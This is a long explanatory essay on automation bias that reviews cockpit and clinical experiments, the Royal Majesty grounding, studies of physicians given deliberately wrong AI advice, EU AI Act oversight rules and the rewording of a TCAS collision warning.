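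AECL at first planned to keep the malfunction codes, and to keep pauses for some dose-rate and beam-tilt faults. The FDA insisted on better warnings and on suspending treatment for these faults. Under the final plan, of July 1987, operators had to re-enter the full prescription after any interruption related to dose measurement. The plan also replaced the cryptic messages and added a hardware circuit that shut off the beam after a single high pulse. Because AECL made these changes together, no one could tell from later experience with the machine how much the new wording helped.

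Radiotherapy machines still stop regularly. In *Operational Insights From the Longitudinal Analysis of a Linear Accelerator Machine Log*, Hoisak, Kim and colleagues (2021) counted 1,234 staff-reported faults on four machines over 677 working days, or about one for every 77 treatment sessions. Only 153 forced staff to reschedule or cancel treatments. Some machines also still use short codes. *Experience with an online helpdesk for equipment fault reporting* lists XDRS for an excess dose rate and UDR1 for an under dose rate, and the machines' user manual explains both abbreviations. These codes are as terse as "Malfunction 54", but they distinguish too much radiation from too little.

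## The automation bias experiments

The operator at Tyler had little besides the screen to guide her when she pressed P. In the best-known experiments on automation bias, people had accurate instruments they could have used to catch the machine's mistakes, but often didn't. Psychologists began this work in the early 1990s, mostly in simulated cockpits. Medical researchers now run similar experiments with doctors and AI.

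*Automation Bias*, a 1998 study of airline pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, linked the bias to two kinds of error. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the machine did not report it, such as overlooking a dead pump in the chemical plant because no alert came. A *commission error* is following a machine's wrong report or advice despite available evidence against it, such as shutting down a healthy pump on a false alert while the flow meter reads normal.

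### Steady reliability and complacency

Complacency means checking a machine too little because it has usually been right. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested whether consistent reliability encourages it. In their first experiment, 24 volunteers used a simplified flight simulation in which they kept a target centred with a joystick, managed fuel and supervised an automated system that was supposed to detect and correct engine faults. The automation caught a constant share of faults for some volunteers, while for others its reliability alternated between high and low every ten minutes.

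People whose automation had constant reliability noticed about a third of the faults it missed, while people whose automation varied in reliability noticed about four-fifths. In a second experiment, where monitoring was the only task, people detected faults very efficiently whether or not the reliability varied. The faults were therefore easy enough to see, but people with other work to do had stopped looking for them. Those whose automation kept changing in reliability had more reason to keep looking.

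### Pilots and a false engine fire

Mosier and colleagues wanted to know whether professionals made the same errors. They tested 25 airline pilots, all used to computerised cockpits, in a flight simulator. The automation failed several times without alerting them, for example by not loading a new altitude correctly, although other displays showed what had happened. The pilots missed more than half of these failures. A message also falsely reported an engine fire while the engine's other instruments read normal, and pilots shut the engine down.

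The fire event is weaker evidence of bias than it first seems. A pilot might reasonably act on a doubtful warning, because ignoring a real fire may lose the aircraft, while an airliner can usually fly with one engine shut down. But the pilots' later descriptions suggest that they were not only being cautious. Mosier and colleagues report that pilots tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. A pilot who has acted on a fire message may sincerely recall other signs of fire. This is also a reason to treat testimony about real incidents with care, including Petrov's interviews and the depositions in the Therac-25 cases.

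### Students with and without an aid

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that, unlike the previous two, compared people who had an automated aid with people who had none. She published the experiment with Mosier and Burdick in 1999. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They tracked a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges entered a red zone. Half of the students also had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers told this group that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

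The flights included 100 events. The aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six. The table shows the average number of correct responses. For the group without an aid, the figure for the wrong-instruction events is the total minus the other rows.

| Events | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
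| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | About 6 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce (omission errors), compared with 3% for students without it. Students with the aid also followed about two-thirds of its wrong instructions (commission errors), and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. The aid still improved their overall score because it helped with the events it handled correctly, which were far more common.

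The students underestimated the aid. It announced 94% of events, but their average guess was 81%, and they underestimated the accuracy of its instructions by a similar amount. In the report's terms, their trust was slightly too low, but their reliance was too high. Warning them not to overestimate the machine's reliability would not have helped, because they already underestimated it.

### Why people stop checking

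The simplest explanation is that people skip checks to save effort. Checking a gauge takes attention from the joystick and usually only confirms what the aid has announced. This fits the finding that people monitored well when they had nothing else to do. However, Skitka found that students with the aid tracked the target no better than those without it and rated the work just as hard, so any effort they saved by not checking did not show up in either measure.

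People may also treat the machine as an authority and discount evidence that contradicts it. Skitka tested this with a questionnaire in which 70 students imagined being pilots who smelled smoke after a loud bang. The computer reported a fire in engine 1, but the gauges indicated that engine 2 was failing. The students chose which engine to shut down 18 times, each time with information about how reliable the computer and the gauges were. They generally followed the more reliable source, and when the two were equally reliable they did not significantly favour the computer. Skitka concluded that commission errors happen mainly because people fail to check other sources, not because they check them and side with the computer. The questionnaire presented both readings and gave the students no other tasks, so it may understate how much authority a computer has in a cockpit. In a later experiment,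 published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick attributed commission errors partly to a belief in the aid's superior judgement.

A third possibility is that people share responsibility with the machine. People often put in less effort when they work in a group, and they may treat a machine as another member of the group. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds. This is only a correlation, and the students may have adopted that view to explain their mistakes.

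A person can look at the right instrument without taking in what it shows. Parasuraman and Manzey centred their 2010 review on attention and treated complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of the same process. An operator with several tasks gives less attention to the one that a reliable machine handles. Usually nothing goes wrong, which encourages the operator to give it even less. When the machine fails, the operator may not look at the raw data, or may look while thinking about something else. The review found the problem in experts as well as novices and concluded that simple practice did not remove it.

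The attention account implies that better wording has limited benefits. When a machine fails to report a problem, there is no message to reword. Commission errors do involve a message, and Skitka tried changing it.

### Accountability, training and a second person

In a second experiment, Skitka added the word "Verify" to every instruction the aid gave half of the participants. This had no effect on either kind of error. The word appeared beside both right and wrong instructions, so it didn't help people decide which ones to check.

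The experiment also tested training and teamwork. It involved 144 students, 48 of whom worked alone and 96 in pairs. On average they made 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, out of a possible six of each. Pairs did no better than individuals. The co-pilots also had to solve arithmetic problems, so monitoring was not their only task, but real co-pilots have other work too.

Telling participants that they *must* check every instruction did not significantly reduce errors. Participants whose training explained omission and commission errors and how to avoid both made 2.59 commission errors on average, a third fewer than the 3.84 made by those with ordinary training. The explanation made no difference to omission errors. A wrong instruction can remind people of the lesson, but nothing reminds them when the aid fails to announce an event.

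Results on accountability are mixed. In the 1998 simulator study, making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Mosier and colleagues found in a post hoc analysis that pilots who *felt* accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but feeling accountable may have reflected a pilot's carefulness more than caused it. In the 2000 experiment, students made fewer errors when the researchers held them accountable for their accuracy or overall performance.

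### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

In a real case, an omission error lasted more than a day before the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground on a shoal near Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, on the night of 10 June 1995. The ship was sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard and was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

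Less than an hour after the ship left Bermuda, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. The receiver lost the satellite signal and switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its speed and heading without allowing for wind or current. The autopilot could not detect the switch and kept steering by the estimate while wind and waves pushed the ship west-southwest.

The receiver did give a warning, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). It chirped like a wristwatch alarm for one second in total, then showed "SOL", meaning it had no valid satellite position, and "DR", for dead reckoning, on a display about three inches high. It could also have triggered a louder external alarm, but nobody had connected one. All the watch officers testified that they knew what the abbreviations meant but had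 not seen them during their watches.

Nobody at the hospital understood the conspicuous "Malfunction 54" message, whereas the ship's officers knew what "DR" meant but overlooked it. The receiver went silent after the first second and kept displaying a position as if nothing had changed. A louder or longer alarm might therefore have prevented the accident, which is one of the stronger real examples of why a message's delivery matters.

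The other displays seemed to confirm that position. The officers plotted the ship's course on the chart from the GPS, and the radar map used the same data. The master visited the bridge several times, and both showed him the ship on track. Their agreement was weak evidence that the position was right, because both relied on the GPS. The five missile detections at Serpukhov-15 probably shared a source too.

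The bridge had a second, independent receiver that used Loran-C, a navigation system based on radio stations on land, but the officers treated it as a backup. The chief officer testified that he compared the positions from the two receivers at 5 and 6 p.m. and found them about a mile apart. That is hard to reconcile with the error of at least 15 miles that the master discovered after the grounding at 10:25 p.m. The chief officer also identified a radar target as the buoy marking the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, because it appeared when and where he expected. Glare on the water kept him from seeing it.

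The second officer, who relieved him, never saw the next buoy but told the master that he had. He later explained that he "checked the GPS and was on track". Lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights to port, and later blue and white water straight ahead. By their account, he acknowledged each report but did nothing. Ships in the traffic lanes could not normally see the flashing red lights on Nantucket's radio towers. According to Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II*, a shallow-water alarm would also have sounded over the shoals if the crew had not left its threshold at zero metres.

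The officers made an omission error when they missed the loss of the satellite signal. Continuing to rely on the displayed position after the lookouts' reports was closer to a commission error, because the second officer then had evidence that the position was wrong. The NTSB included the officers' overreliance on automation in the probable cause, along with poor training, the design of the bridge system and the second officer's failure to act on the signs that the ship was off course.

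### Doctors with wrong advice

Recent experiments have mostly tested commission errors, because it is easy to give doctors bad advice and count how often they follow it. One of the largest effects comes from a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

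Language models can mislead doctors too. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half of them received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports average diagnostic reasoning scores of 73.3% in this group and 84.9% in the group with error-free recommendations. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. About 70% of participants chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

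The design makes the cause of that difference uncertain. The comparison group received correct advice, which may have raised its score above what it would have been without advice. Some of the 14 points may therefore reflect the benefit of correct advice rather than the harm of bad advice. Measuring the harm requires knowing how the same physicians would have answered without any advice.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered questions about skin disease, first alone and then after seeing a language model's answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of 736 decisions, the physicians corrected 110 after seeing the model's answer and changed 23 from right to wrong. When a physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 64.6% of the time.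 Chanda and colleagues point out that this figure would have been near zero if the physicians had deferred to the model indiscriminately.

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 study of X-ray interpretation, similarly found that participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. Among students, the drop was 9.6 points. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* also identifies young specialists as the most vulnerable.

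In small samples, some doctors resisted bad advice completely. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports an experiment in which nine readers examined brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in weakened blood vessels. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of scans unremarkable without the AI, but only 23% when the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there. Very experienced readers rated 63% unremarkable in both cases. This is thin evidence that expertise gives full protection, because each percentage comes from only 30 readings and bad advice did sway the very experienced radiologists in the mammogram study.

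A null result can also depend on what researchers measure. In a 2026 simulation, trainee radiologists received wrong risk estimates from a language model while assessing breast images. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports no significant drop in how accurately they categorised the images, but their decisions about what to do next got worse. In 19.4% of the cases they categorised correctly, they still changed the patient's management to follow the wrong estimate.

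Information about the likely quality of each recommendation seems to help. In another trial, 72 physicians worked through six cases, again with deliberate errors in three of ChatGPT's recommendations. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a numerical rating and a coloured traffic light based on the judgements of three other language models. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that this group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. Skitka's "Verify" had no effect, perhaps because it was the same every time, whereas the traffic light could differ between good and bad advice. The trial tested all the cues together, so it can't show how much the traffic light contributed.

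The models in these trials are older than the best ones now available. Better models should mislead doctors less often. But if Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's results carry over to medicine, doctors who use a model that is almost always right may catch a smaller share of its remaining errors.

### When following the machine is reasonable

Critics object that some of this behaviour is not a bias. An operator has limited time, and it can be sensible to follow a machine that is usually right and accept an occasional mistake. Suppose a machine is wrong with probability *p*, an uncaught error does harm *L*, and a check that would catch it takes effort *c*, with harm and effort measured on the same scale. Checking is worthwhile only if *p* × *L* exceeds *c*. If *L* is 50 times *c*, the operator should check a machine that is wrong 6% of the time, because the expected harm avoided is 3 times the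 effort of checking. If the machine is wrong 1% of the time, the expected harm avoided is only half the effort, and the operator does better to trust it.

Moray and Inagaki argued in 2000 that missing a failure does not prove an operator was complacent, because even an operator who checks each instrument at the optimal rate will miss some failures. To prove complacency, a researcher has to show that the operator checked less often than the optimal rate.

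The students in Skitka's experiment illustrate the objection. Compared with the group that had no aid, they gained about 11 correct responses on ordinary events and lost about 6 on the 12 events where the aid failed. If all events mattered equally, using the aid was a good choice despite the errors. It was a bad choice if mistakes on those 12 events were, on average, nearly twice as serious as mistakes on the others.

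The students could have done better than either group did, because they had accurate gauges and an accurate map on the same screen and knew it. Bias should therefore be measured against the other evidence an operator has and can realistically check, rather than against performance without the machine. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) apply a similar standard to AI. They argue that someone who accepts every recommendation from an accurate system may perform well but is merely complying with it, whereas appropriate reliance requires telling right advice from wrong in individual cases.

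By this standard, the officers of the Royal Majesty relied too much on the GPS. Comparing it with the Loran-C took very little time. Even if the chance of a $7 million grounding had been only one in 100,000 per voyage, the expected loss would have been $70, which is a lot to risk to avoid a quick check, and that figure excludes the danger to the people aboard.

The skin disease experiment is harder to explain as a failure to seek evidence, because the physicians did look at evidence beyond the model's answer. Chanda and colleagues asked them to judge whether the model's sources supported that answer. When the model was wrong and the physician had first been right, physicians kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if they saw no support for the model's answer in the sources, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought a source supported it. These numbers are small, and the physicians' own judgements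 defined the two groups, so those already doubting their answer may have been more inclined to see support. The sources were a weak check because the model had selected them, which made them less independent of its answer than the gauges in Skitka's experiment were of the aid.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include AI that sorts emergency calls by priority. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the article calls automation bias.

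The experiments suggest that making operators aware of automation bias has a limited effect. Explaining the bias to students reduced their commission errors by a third but left their omission errors unchanged, and 20 hours of AI training did not protect the physicians in Pakistan from bad advice. The power to override a system helps only if the operator notices that the system is wrong.

Article 14 requires at least two competent people to separately confirm any identification made by a system that recognizes people remotely from their faces or other physical features before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for uses such as policing and border control. Skitka's pairs did no better than individuals, but they watched the same screen and shared the job. Separate confirmation might work better because neither person can leave the checking to the other, although both could still defer to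 the same machine.

Article 14 of the Act was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to postpone this to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover, the agreed date is 2 August 2028.

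## The 2004 experiment on courteous and rude automation

Adding "Verify" to every instruction did not help Skitka's students, but a message's tone also depends on its timing. *Trust and Etiquette in High-Criticality Automated Systems* (Parasuraman and Miller, 2004) reports an experiment that varied when a machine gave advice. People diagnosed engine faults better when the advice did not interrupt them. The machine's politeness consisted almost entirely of waiting, though later researchers have cited the result as evidence that people trust polite automation more.

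Parasuraman and Miller argue that etiquette lets people read meaning and intention into what someone does or fails to do. They concede in a footnote that users may perceive etiquette rather than the machine exhibiting it. They apply the idea to real failures. A human navigator who lost the satellite signal would have told the captain, so the officers of the Royal Majesty took the lack of any notice to mean that all was well. A junior colleague who kept raising false alarms would seem inconsiderate as well as unreliable, because each alarm takes up a superior's time. Both cases can be explained without etiquette, since a quiet warning is easy to miss and frequent false alarms make the next alarm less likely to be true. Parasuraman and Miller describe their etiquette explanations as interpretations and say they wanted a controlled test.

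### Patient and interrupting advice

The 16 participants, a mix of general aviation pilots and non-pilots, used a flight simulation like the one in the 1993 complacency experiments, again with an automated aid that monitored the engines. When the aid detected a possible fault, it displayed text telling them what to examine. One example began, "The Engine Pressure Ratio (EPR) is approaching Yellow Zone. Please check." It then recommended checking the exhaust temperature as well, because engine 1 might have flamed out, meaning its combustion had stopped. The message thus added a check to make and a possible cause to the literal reading.

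The advice was correct on either six or eight of every ten malfunctions. The aid delivered it in one of two styles.

| Situation | Patient style | Interrupting style |
|---|---|---|
| The aid has new advice | Advice appears after a five-second warning | Advice appears without warning |
| The operator is already making the recommended check | No advice appears | Advice appears anyway |
| The operator has not finished the current query | The aid waits before prompting the next one | The aid prompts the next one at once |

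Parasuraman and Miller do not describe any difference in wording between the styles, though the example includes "please". Participants still read an attitude into the timing. One hated being interrupted in the middle of a diagnosis, and another said the patient computer "was nice to direct me to the next question".

People diagnosed more faults correctly when the aid was more reliable (significant at the 1% level) and when it was patient rather than interrupting (significant at the 5% level). They did almost as well with patient advice that was right 60% of the time as with interrupting advice that was right 80% of the time. Trust ratings followed the same pattern.

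The evidence for the near-tie is weak. Parasuraman and Miller found no significant difference between the two conditions, but a test with 16 participants can easily miss a real one. A comparison of two groups of eight, for example, has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.5 standard deviations, which for men's height is a gap of about 10 cm between the group averages. Small experiments that do find a significant effect also tend to overestimate its size. Parasuraman and Miller called their results preliminary.

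### Interruption or rudeness

Parasuraman and Miller ran a control group of four people to test whether interruptions hurt performance even when people didn't find them rude. They interrupted this group with general reminders, such as to check the engines while flying. In the intrusive version, reminders appeared without warning, whatever the person was doing. In the other version, reminders appeared after a warning, or not at all if the person was busy with a diagnosis.

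In the control group, reliability still significantly affected diagnosis and trust, but intrusiveness did not. Parasuraman and Miller took this as a sign that rudeness had caused the worse results in the main experiment. They used "rudeness" to mean nagging people to do what they were already doing, which felt like being told to hurry up.

Four people are too few to establish that intrusiveness made no difference. Finding an effect in one group but not in another also doesn't prove that the two effects differ. That requires a direct comparison, which the article doesn't report.

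The control group's messages also differed in more than rudeness. Parasuraman and Miller note that people could ignore the general reminders more easily. They could not safely ignore specific advice, because it might contain something new. Suppose an operator in the chemical plant is already comparing pump 2's pressure with its flow when CHECK PUMP 2 FLOW appears. She has to work out whether the message refers to that check or to a second problem, and she may lose her place. This would slow her down even if she took no offence. An aid that stays silent during a check avoids this interruption, and a five-second warning gives her time to reach a stopping point. The patient style may have helped for these reasons, and the feeling of being treated well may have been a side effect.

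### Can good manners hide bad advice?

People performed best, and trusted the aid most, when it was both reliable and patient. Parasuraman and Miller cite this result in response to readers who may be disturbed by the idea that patience can make up for unreliable advice, since it seems to excuse poor automation that "puts on a nice face". That idea might also tempt a manufacturer to spend its money on making an aid polite instead of accurate.

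Their reply is a good reason to keep improving accuracy, but it doesn't settle whether operators can tell how accurate a patient aid is. The patient style raised trust without making the advice more accurate. Some of the extra trust was deserved, because people performed better with the patient aid. But operators who like an aid may also check its advice less. To test this, a researcher would have to count separately how often people accepted right and wrong advice. The 2004 article reports only the overall share of correct diagnoses.

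A follow-up that Parasuraman co-wrote gives some support to the worry. De Visser, Shaw and colleagues (2009), in *Could you be a little nicer?*, asked 14 people to monitor a group of unmanned vehicles in a firefighting simulation and send them to rescue locations. An automated assistant recommended where to send them in a friendly or rude tone, and was right 60% or 80% of the time. People knew least about what was happening when the assistant was friendly and only 60% reliable. They also made more accurate decisions with the rude voice, though the 2004 result would suggest the opposite. These findings were also preliminary, and the sample was even smaller.

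Politeness may not sway people when the errors are obvious. In *Politeness cannot make up for robots' errors*, Kumar, Itzhak and colleagues (2026) had 59 young adults with engineering backgrounds work with a mobile robot or a robot arm. The polite version greeted them, offered choices and avoided imposing its actions, while the strict version did none of this. With both robots, participants rated a strict robot that made no mistakes above a polite one that made some. However, the study measured opinions, not how well people caught the errors. A robot's wrong action is also probably easier to notice than a wrong engine diagnosis, which looks the same on the screen as a right one.

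### Praise and scolding in the Clemson study

In his master's thesis, *The Impact of Automation Etiquette on User Performance and Trust*, Guyton (2021) criticised the 2004 experiment for its small sample, for testing only a high-stakes task and for not examining workload. His own experiment, at Clemson University in South Carolina, was much larger and used different wording. He recruited 208 students to take part online and analysed data from 204.

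Each student did one of two tasks that were nearly identical apart from their story. Some played a taxi dispatcher who had ten seconds to match the closest taxi and customer on a map. Others played a battlefield commander matching friendly units with enemy ones. An aid listed possible pairs, either in random order with their distances or sorted from best to worst. Its calculations were right 60% or 80% of the time.

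Participants received polite or rude feedback after each choice. Polite feedback for a correct answer was, for example, "great job, you matched the best pair, keep it up", and errors brought an apology and encouragement. Rude feedback for a correct answer was just "correct answer", while a mistake could bring "you are wrong, you cost the company the fare", in red with an exclamation mark.

In the taxi task, students who received rude feedback chose correctly 68.9% of the time, compared with 64.3% for the others, although Guyton had expected the polite version to produce better performance. In the battlefield task, both groups scored about 65%. Total trust in the aid did not differ between the groups. Rude feedback made the battlefield task feel like harder work, but not the taxi task.

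Polite feedback increased one score on the trust questionnaire from 62.8 to 66.7, on a scale of 10 to 100. The question asked how confident students were that they could succeed *without* the aid, so a higher score indicates confidence in themselves. Guyton nevertheless counts the increase as partial support for the idea that people trust polite automation more. When the aid sorted its list, students who received rude feedback said they relied on the aid more than those who received polite feedback did.

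These answers suggest that scolding may have improved results by making students doubt themselves and rely more on the aid, which was usually right. The published version of the study, *The role of automation etiquette and task-criticality on performance, workload, automation reliance*, supports this explanation. It reports that rudeness could increase automation bias and reliance, and that this improved performance when the aid was most capable, with a sorted list and 80% reliability. Relying more on an aid that was usually wrong would make performance worse.

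Guyton offers other explanations. The rude feedback was more direct, the red text may have caught students' attention, and a little pressure can improve performance on an easy task. Students who received rude feedback also rated their task as more important. Because wording, length, colour and punctuation changed together, the experiment can't separate these causes.

The statistics also make the difference look more certain than it is. Ninety-seven students did the taxi task, but the test comparing polite and rude feedback used nearly 380 observations, because it counted each student's four blocks of trials separately. A student who did well in one block probably did well in the others, so the observations were not independent. Even if we accept the test's result, the style of feedback explained only about 2% of the variation in accuracy.

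The quality of the help mattered much more. Sorting the list raised accuracy from 60.0% to 72.4%. Raising the aid's reliability from 60% to 80% added only 2.4 percentage points, perhaps because students could check the map themselves.

Guyton's study and the 2004 experiment tested different things, which may explain why their results seem to contradict each other. The Clemson feedback arrived after the student had chosen, so it could not disrupt that choice. Without that disruption, courtesy alone may do little for performance. This fits the view that Parasuraman and Miller's interrupting aid did harm more by breaking people's concentration than by offending them.

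### The submarine periscope

A humanlike voice or face might make people trust a machine more without telling them anything useful. Carter, Loft and Visser (2023), in *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration*, tested this with 98 students at the University of Western Australia and analysed data from 93. Each student viewed 96 ships through a simulated submarine periscope and had to classify each as a warship or merchant vessel and give its heading. An automated adviser called SAM suggested an answer, which the student could accept or replace.

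SAM was right about only half of the ships. For some students it appeared as a humanoid robot, and for others as a camera lens inspired by HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. It also had one of three voices:

- The *monotone* voice had no inflection.
- The *meaningless* voice rose on one part of the answer and fell on the other, at random.
- The *meaningful* voice fell, as in a statement, on anything SAM had right and rose, as in a question, on whichever part it had wrong.

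The researchers measured calibration with *d′* ("d-prime"), a score from signal detection theory:

*d′* = *z*(share of right advice accepted) − *z*(share of wrong advice accepted)

Here *z* converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. A student who accepts 84% of the right advice and 16% of the wrong advice scores about 2, while one who accepts 99% of the right advice and 1% of the wrong advice scores about 4.7. Students scored 4.54 on average with the meaningful voice, 2.16 with the meaningless voice and 2.06 with the monotone. The meaningful voice also made them more confident in the advice they accepted, and they became better at using it during the experiment.

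The comparison between the meaningless voice and the monotone is the best test of humanlike features. Students rated the meaningless voice as more humanlike, yet they were no better with it at deciding when to accept SAM's advice. Carter and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data and, unlike ordinary significance tests, can provide evidence of no difference. The data favoured equal *d′* scores over different ones by a factor of about 4.7, which is moderate evidence.

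The robot's appearance had no apparent effect on trust or calibration either, but this part of the experiment is less convincing because students rated the humanoid and the camera lens as about equally humanlike. In a follow-up survey, 17 people who saw both images rated the humanoid as more humanlike. Students who saw only one image may not have noticed the contrast.

Carter and colleagues explain the results with the Human-Automation Trust Expectation Model (HATEM), which defines trust as a person's confidence that they can predict when the machine will make mistakes. A person forms an expectation, sees how the machine performs and becomes more or less confident in the next prediction. According to the model, humanlike features improve calibration only if they convey information that helps people predict the machine's failures. A friendly face might raise trust at first, but people should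 soon correct that impression as they gain experience with the machine.

The meaningful voice was an unusually favourable test of this model, because its inflection was never wrong. A student who accepted every answer with two falling tones and rejected the rest would always have been right about when to trust SAM. The researchers also told students in this group what the inflections meant and made them practise telling them apart. Real systems can seldom signal their own errors this accurately, as the "highest" reliability rating on Petrov's screen shows. An inflection that was right only 70% of the time would presumably help less, and might persuade people to accept wrong answers that sounded confident.

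The students could also have predicted SAM's errors without the voice. Carter and colleagues' figures for visibility and range imply that SAM was always right in clear weather and in haze at close range, and always wrong otherwise. The researchers had warned the students that SAM struggled in haze and fog, especially at long range. The voice told students something they could partly work out from the picture, but it was easier to use and also showed which half of the answer was wrong. In this way, the voice resembled the traffic light that helped physicians judge ChatGPT's recommendations.

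HATEM fits the 2004 experiment only partly. The patient aid's silence was informative, because it meant the aid had nothing to add to a check already under way. But neither its silence nor its five-second warning helped people predict which advice would be wrong. Under HATEM, patience should not have made them better at rejecting bad advice, even though it raised their trust and their share of correct diagnoses.

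## "Adjust vertical speed": rewording the collision warning in airliners

A pilot can trust a warning, act on it at once and still make things worse if its wording doesn't make clear what to do. This happened repeatedly with "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", a spoken command from the collision avoidance system in airliners. Some pilots climbed or descended faster when they should have slowed their climb or descent. Aviation authorities eventually replaced the command with "Level off, level off", and radar recordings show how pilots respond to the new command.

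### How TCAS II gives a command

Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II). It interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft and calculates the time until each one's closest approach (Chludzinski, *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1*, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, 2009). When that time falls below a threshold, typically 25 to 30 seconds, TCAS issues a *resolution advisory*, a command about climbing or descending.

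A loudspeaker announces the advisory in a short phrase, such as "Climb, climb", while a display shows it to the pilot. On a round vertical speed dial, a red arc covers the speeds to avoid and a green arc marks the speeds to fly. Some cockpits instead use a red shape on the main flight display to cover the nose angles to avoid. Pilots should begin to respond within five seconds and must follow the advisory even if an air traffic controller has told them to do something else.

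Many advisories appear when nobody has made a mistake. Suppose one aircraft is climbing to 21,000 feet while another above it is descending to 22,000. Both crews intend to level off 1,000 feet apart, but TCAS calculates from their current speeds and doesn't account for the altitudes that controllers have assigned. If the aircraft approach each other quickly, TCAS may predict a collision. The advisory can seem like a nuisance alarm to the crews, but they can't be sure that the other aircraft will level off where it should.

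### A command without a direction

"Adjust vertical speed, adjust" was a spoken advisory in version 7.0 of the TCAS software, which Europe required from 2000. It always meant that the pilot should reduce the rate of climb or descent, but "adjust" can also mean "increase". The same four words covered a slower climb, a slower descent and level flight, and only the display showed whether the target was 2,000, 1,000, 500 or 0 feet per minute. IFALPA's *TCAS version 7.1* (2012), a briefing from the international federation of airline pilots' associations, describes it as the only advisory whose spoken part did not make the required manoeuvre clear.

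According to AeroSafety World's *Separation Anxiety* (2009), the designers offered several targets because they expected pilots of converging aircraft to become comfortable with keeping apart by changing their rates of climb or descent, without having to stop or reverse. A pilot might therefore have to slow a climb or descent from 2,500 to 1,000 feet per minute in about three seconds. If the aircraft kept converging too fast, TCAS could issue several increasingly strict targets in quick succession.

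IFALPA uses an encounter at around 34,000 feet to illustrate what could go wrong. One aircraft was climbing at 2,500 feet per minute towards another when its crew heard "Adjust vertical speed, adjust". The display called for 1,000 feet per minute, but the crew increased the climb to 4,500. The other crew received "Climb, climb", and the two aircraft passed 350 feet apart.

The effect of the mistake is easy to estimate. If an advisory comes 25 seconds before the closest point and the pilot takes five seconds to react, about 20 seconds remain for the manoeuvre. The table leaves out the few seconds an aircraft needs to change vertical speed.

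| Response | Rate of climb | Height gained in 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 2,500 ft/min | About 830 ft |
| Correct response to "Adjust" | 1,000 ft/min | About 330 ft |
| Wrong response | 4,500 ft/min | 1,500 ft |
| Correct response to "Level off" | 0 ft/min | 0 ft |

The wrong response puts the aircraft almost 1,200 feet higher than the right response would, which is more than the 1,000 feet that usually separates two assigned levels. A crew that distrusted the machine and ignored the advisory would have been much safer than this crew, which tried to obey it.

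A pilot who responded correctly, by following the green arc and continuing to climb at 500 feet per minute, could still pass through the assigned height, which aviation specialists call a level bust. This often triggered a new advisory for another aircraft above or below.

### Why the display did not prevent the errors

The pilots had the correct speed on the display in front of them, just as Skitka's students had the correct readings on their gauges. But the students often followed a wrong instruction without checking the gauges, whereas the pilots misunderstood a correct TCAS command. In 2009, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, EASA, attributed the errors to pilots misinterpreting both the spoken message and the display. Its *Misinterpretation of ACAS Resolution Advisory (RA) Aural Annunciation Messages* (2009) reminded crews that "adjust" always meant "reduce" and told them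 to check the display every time.

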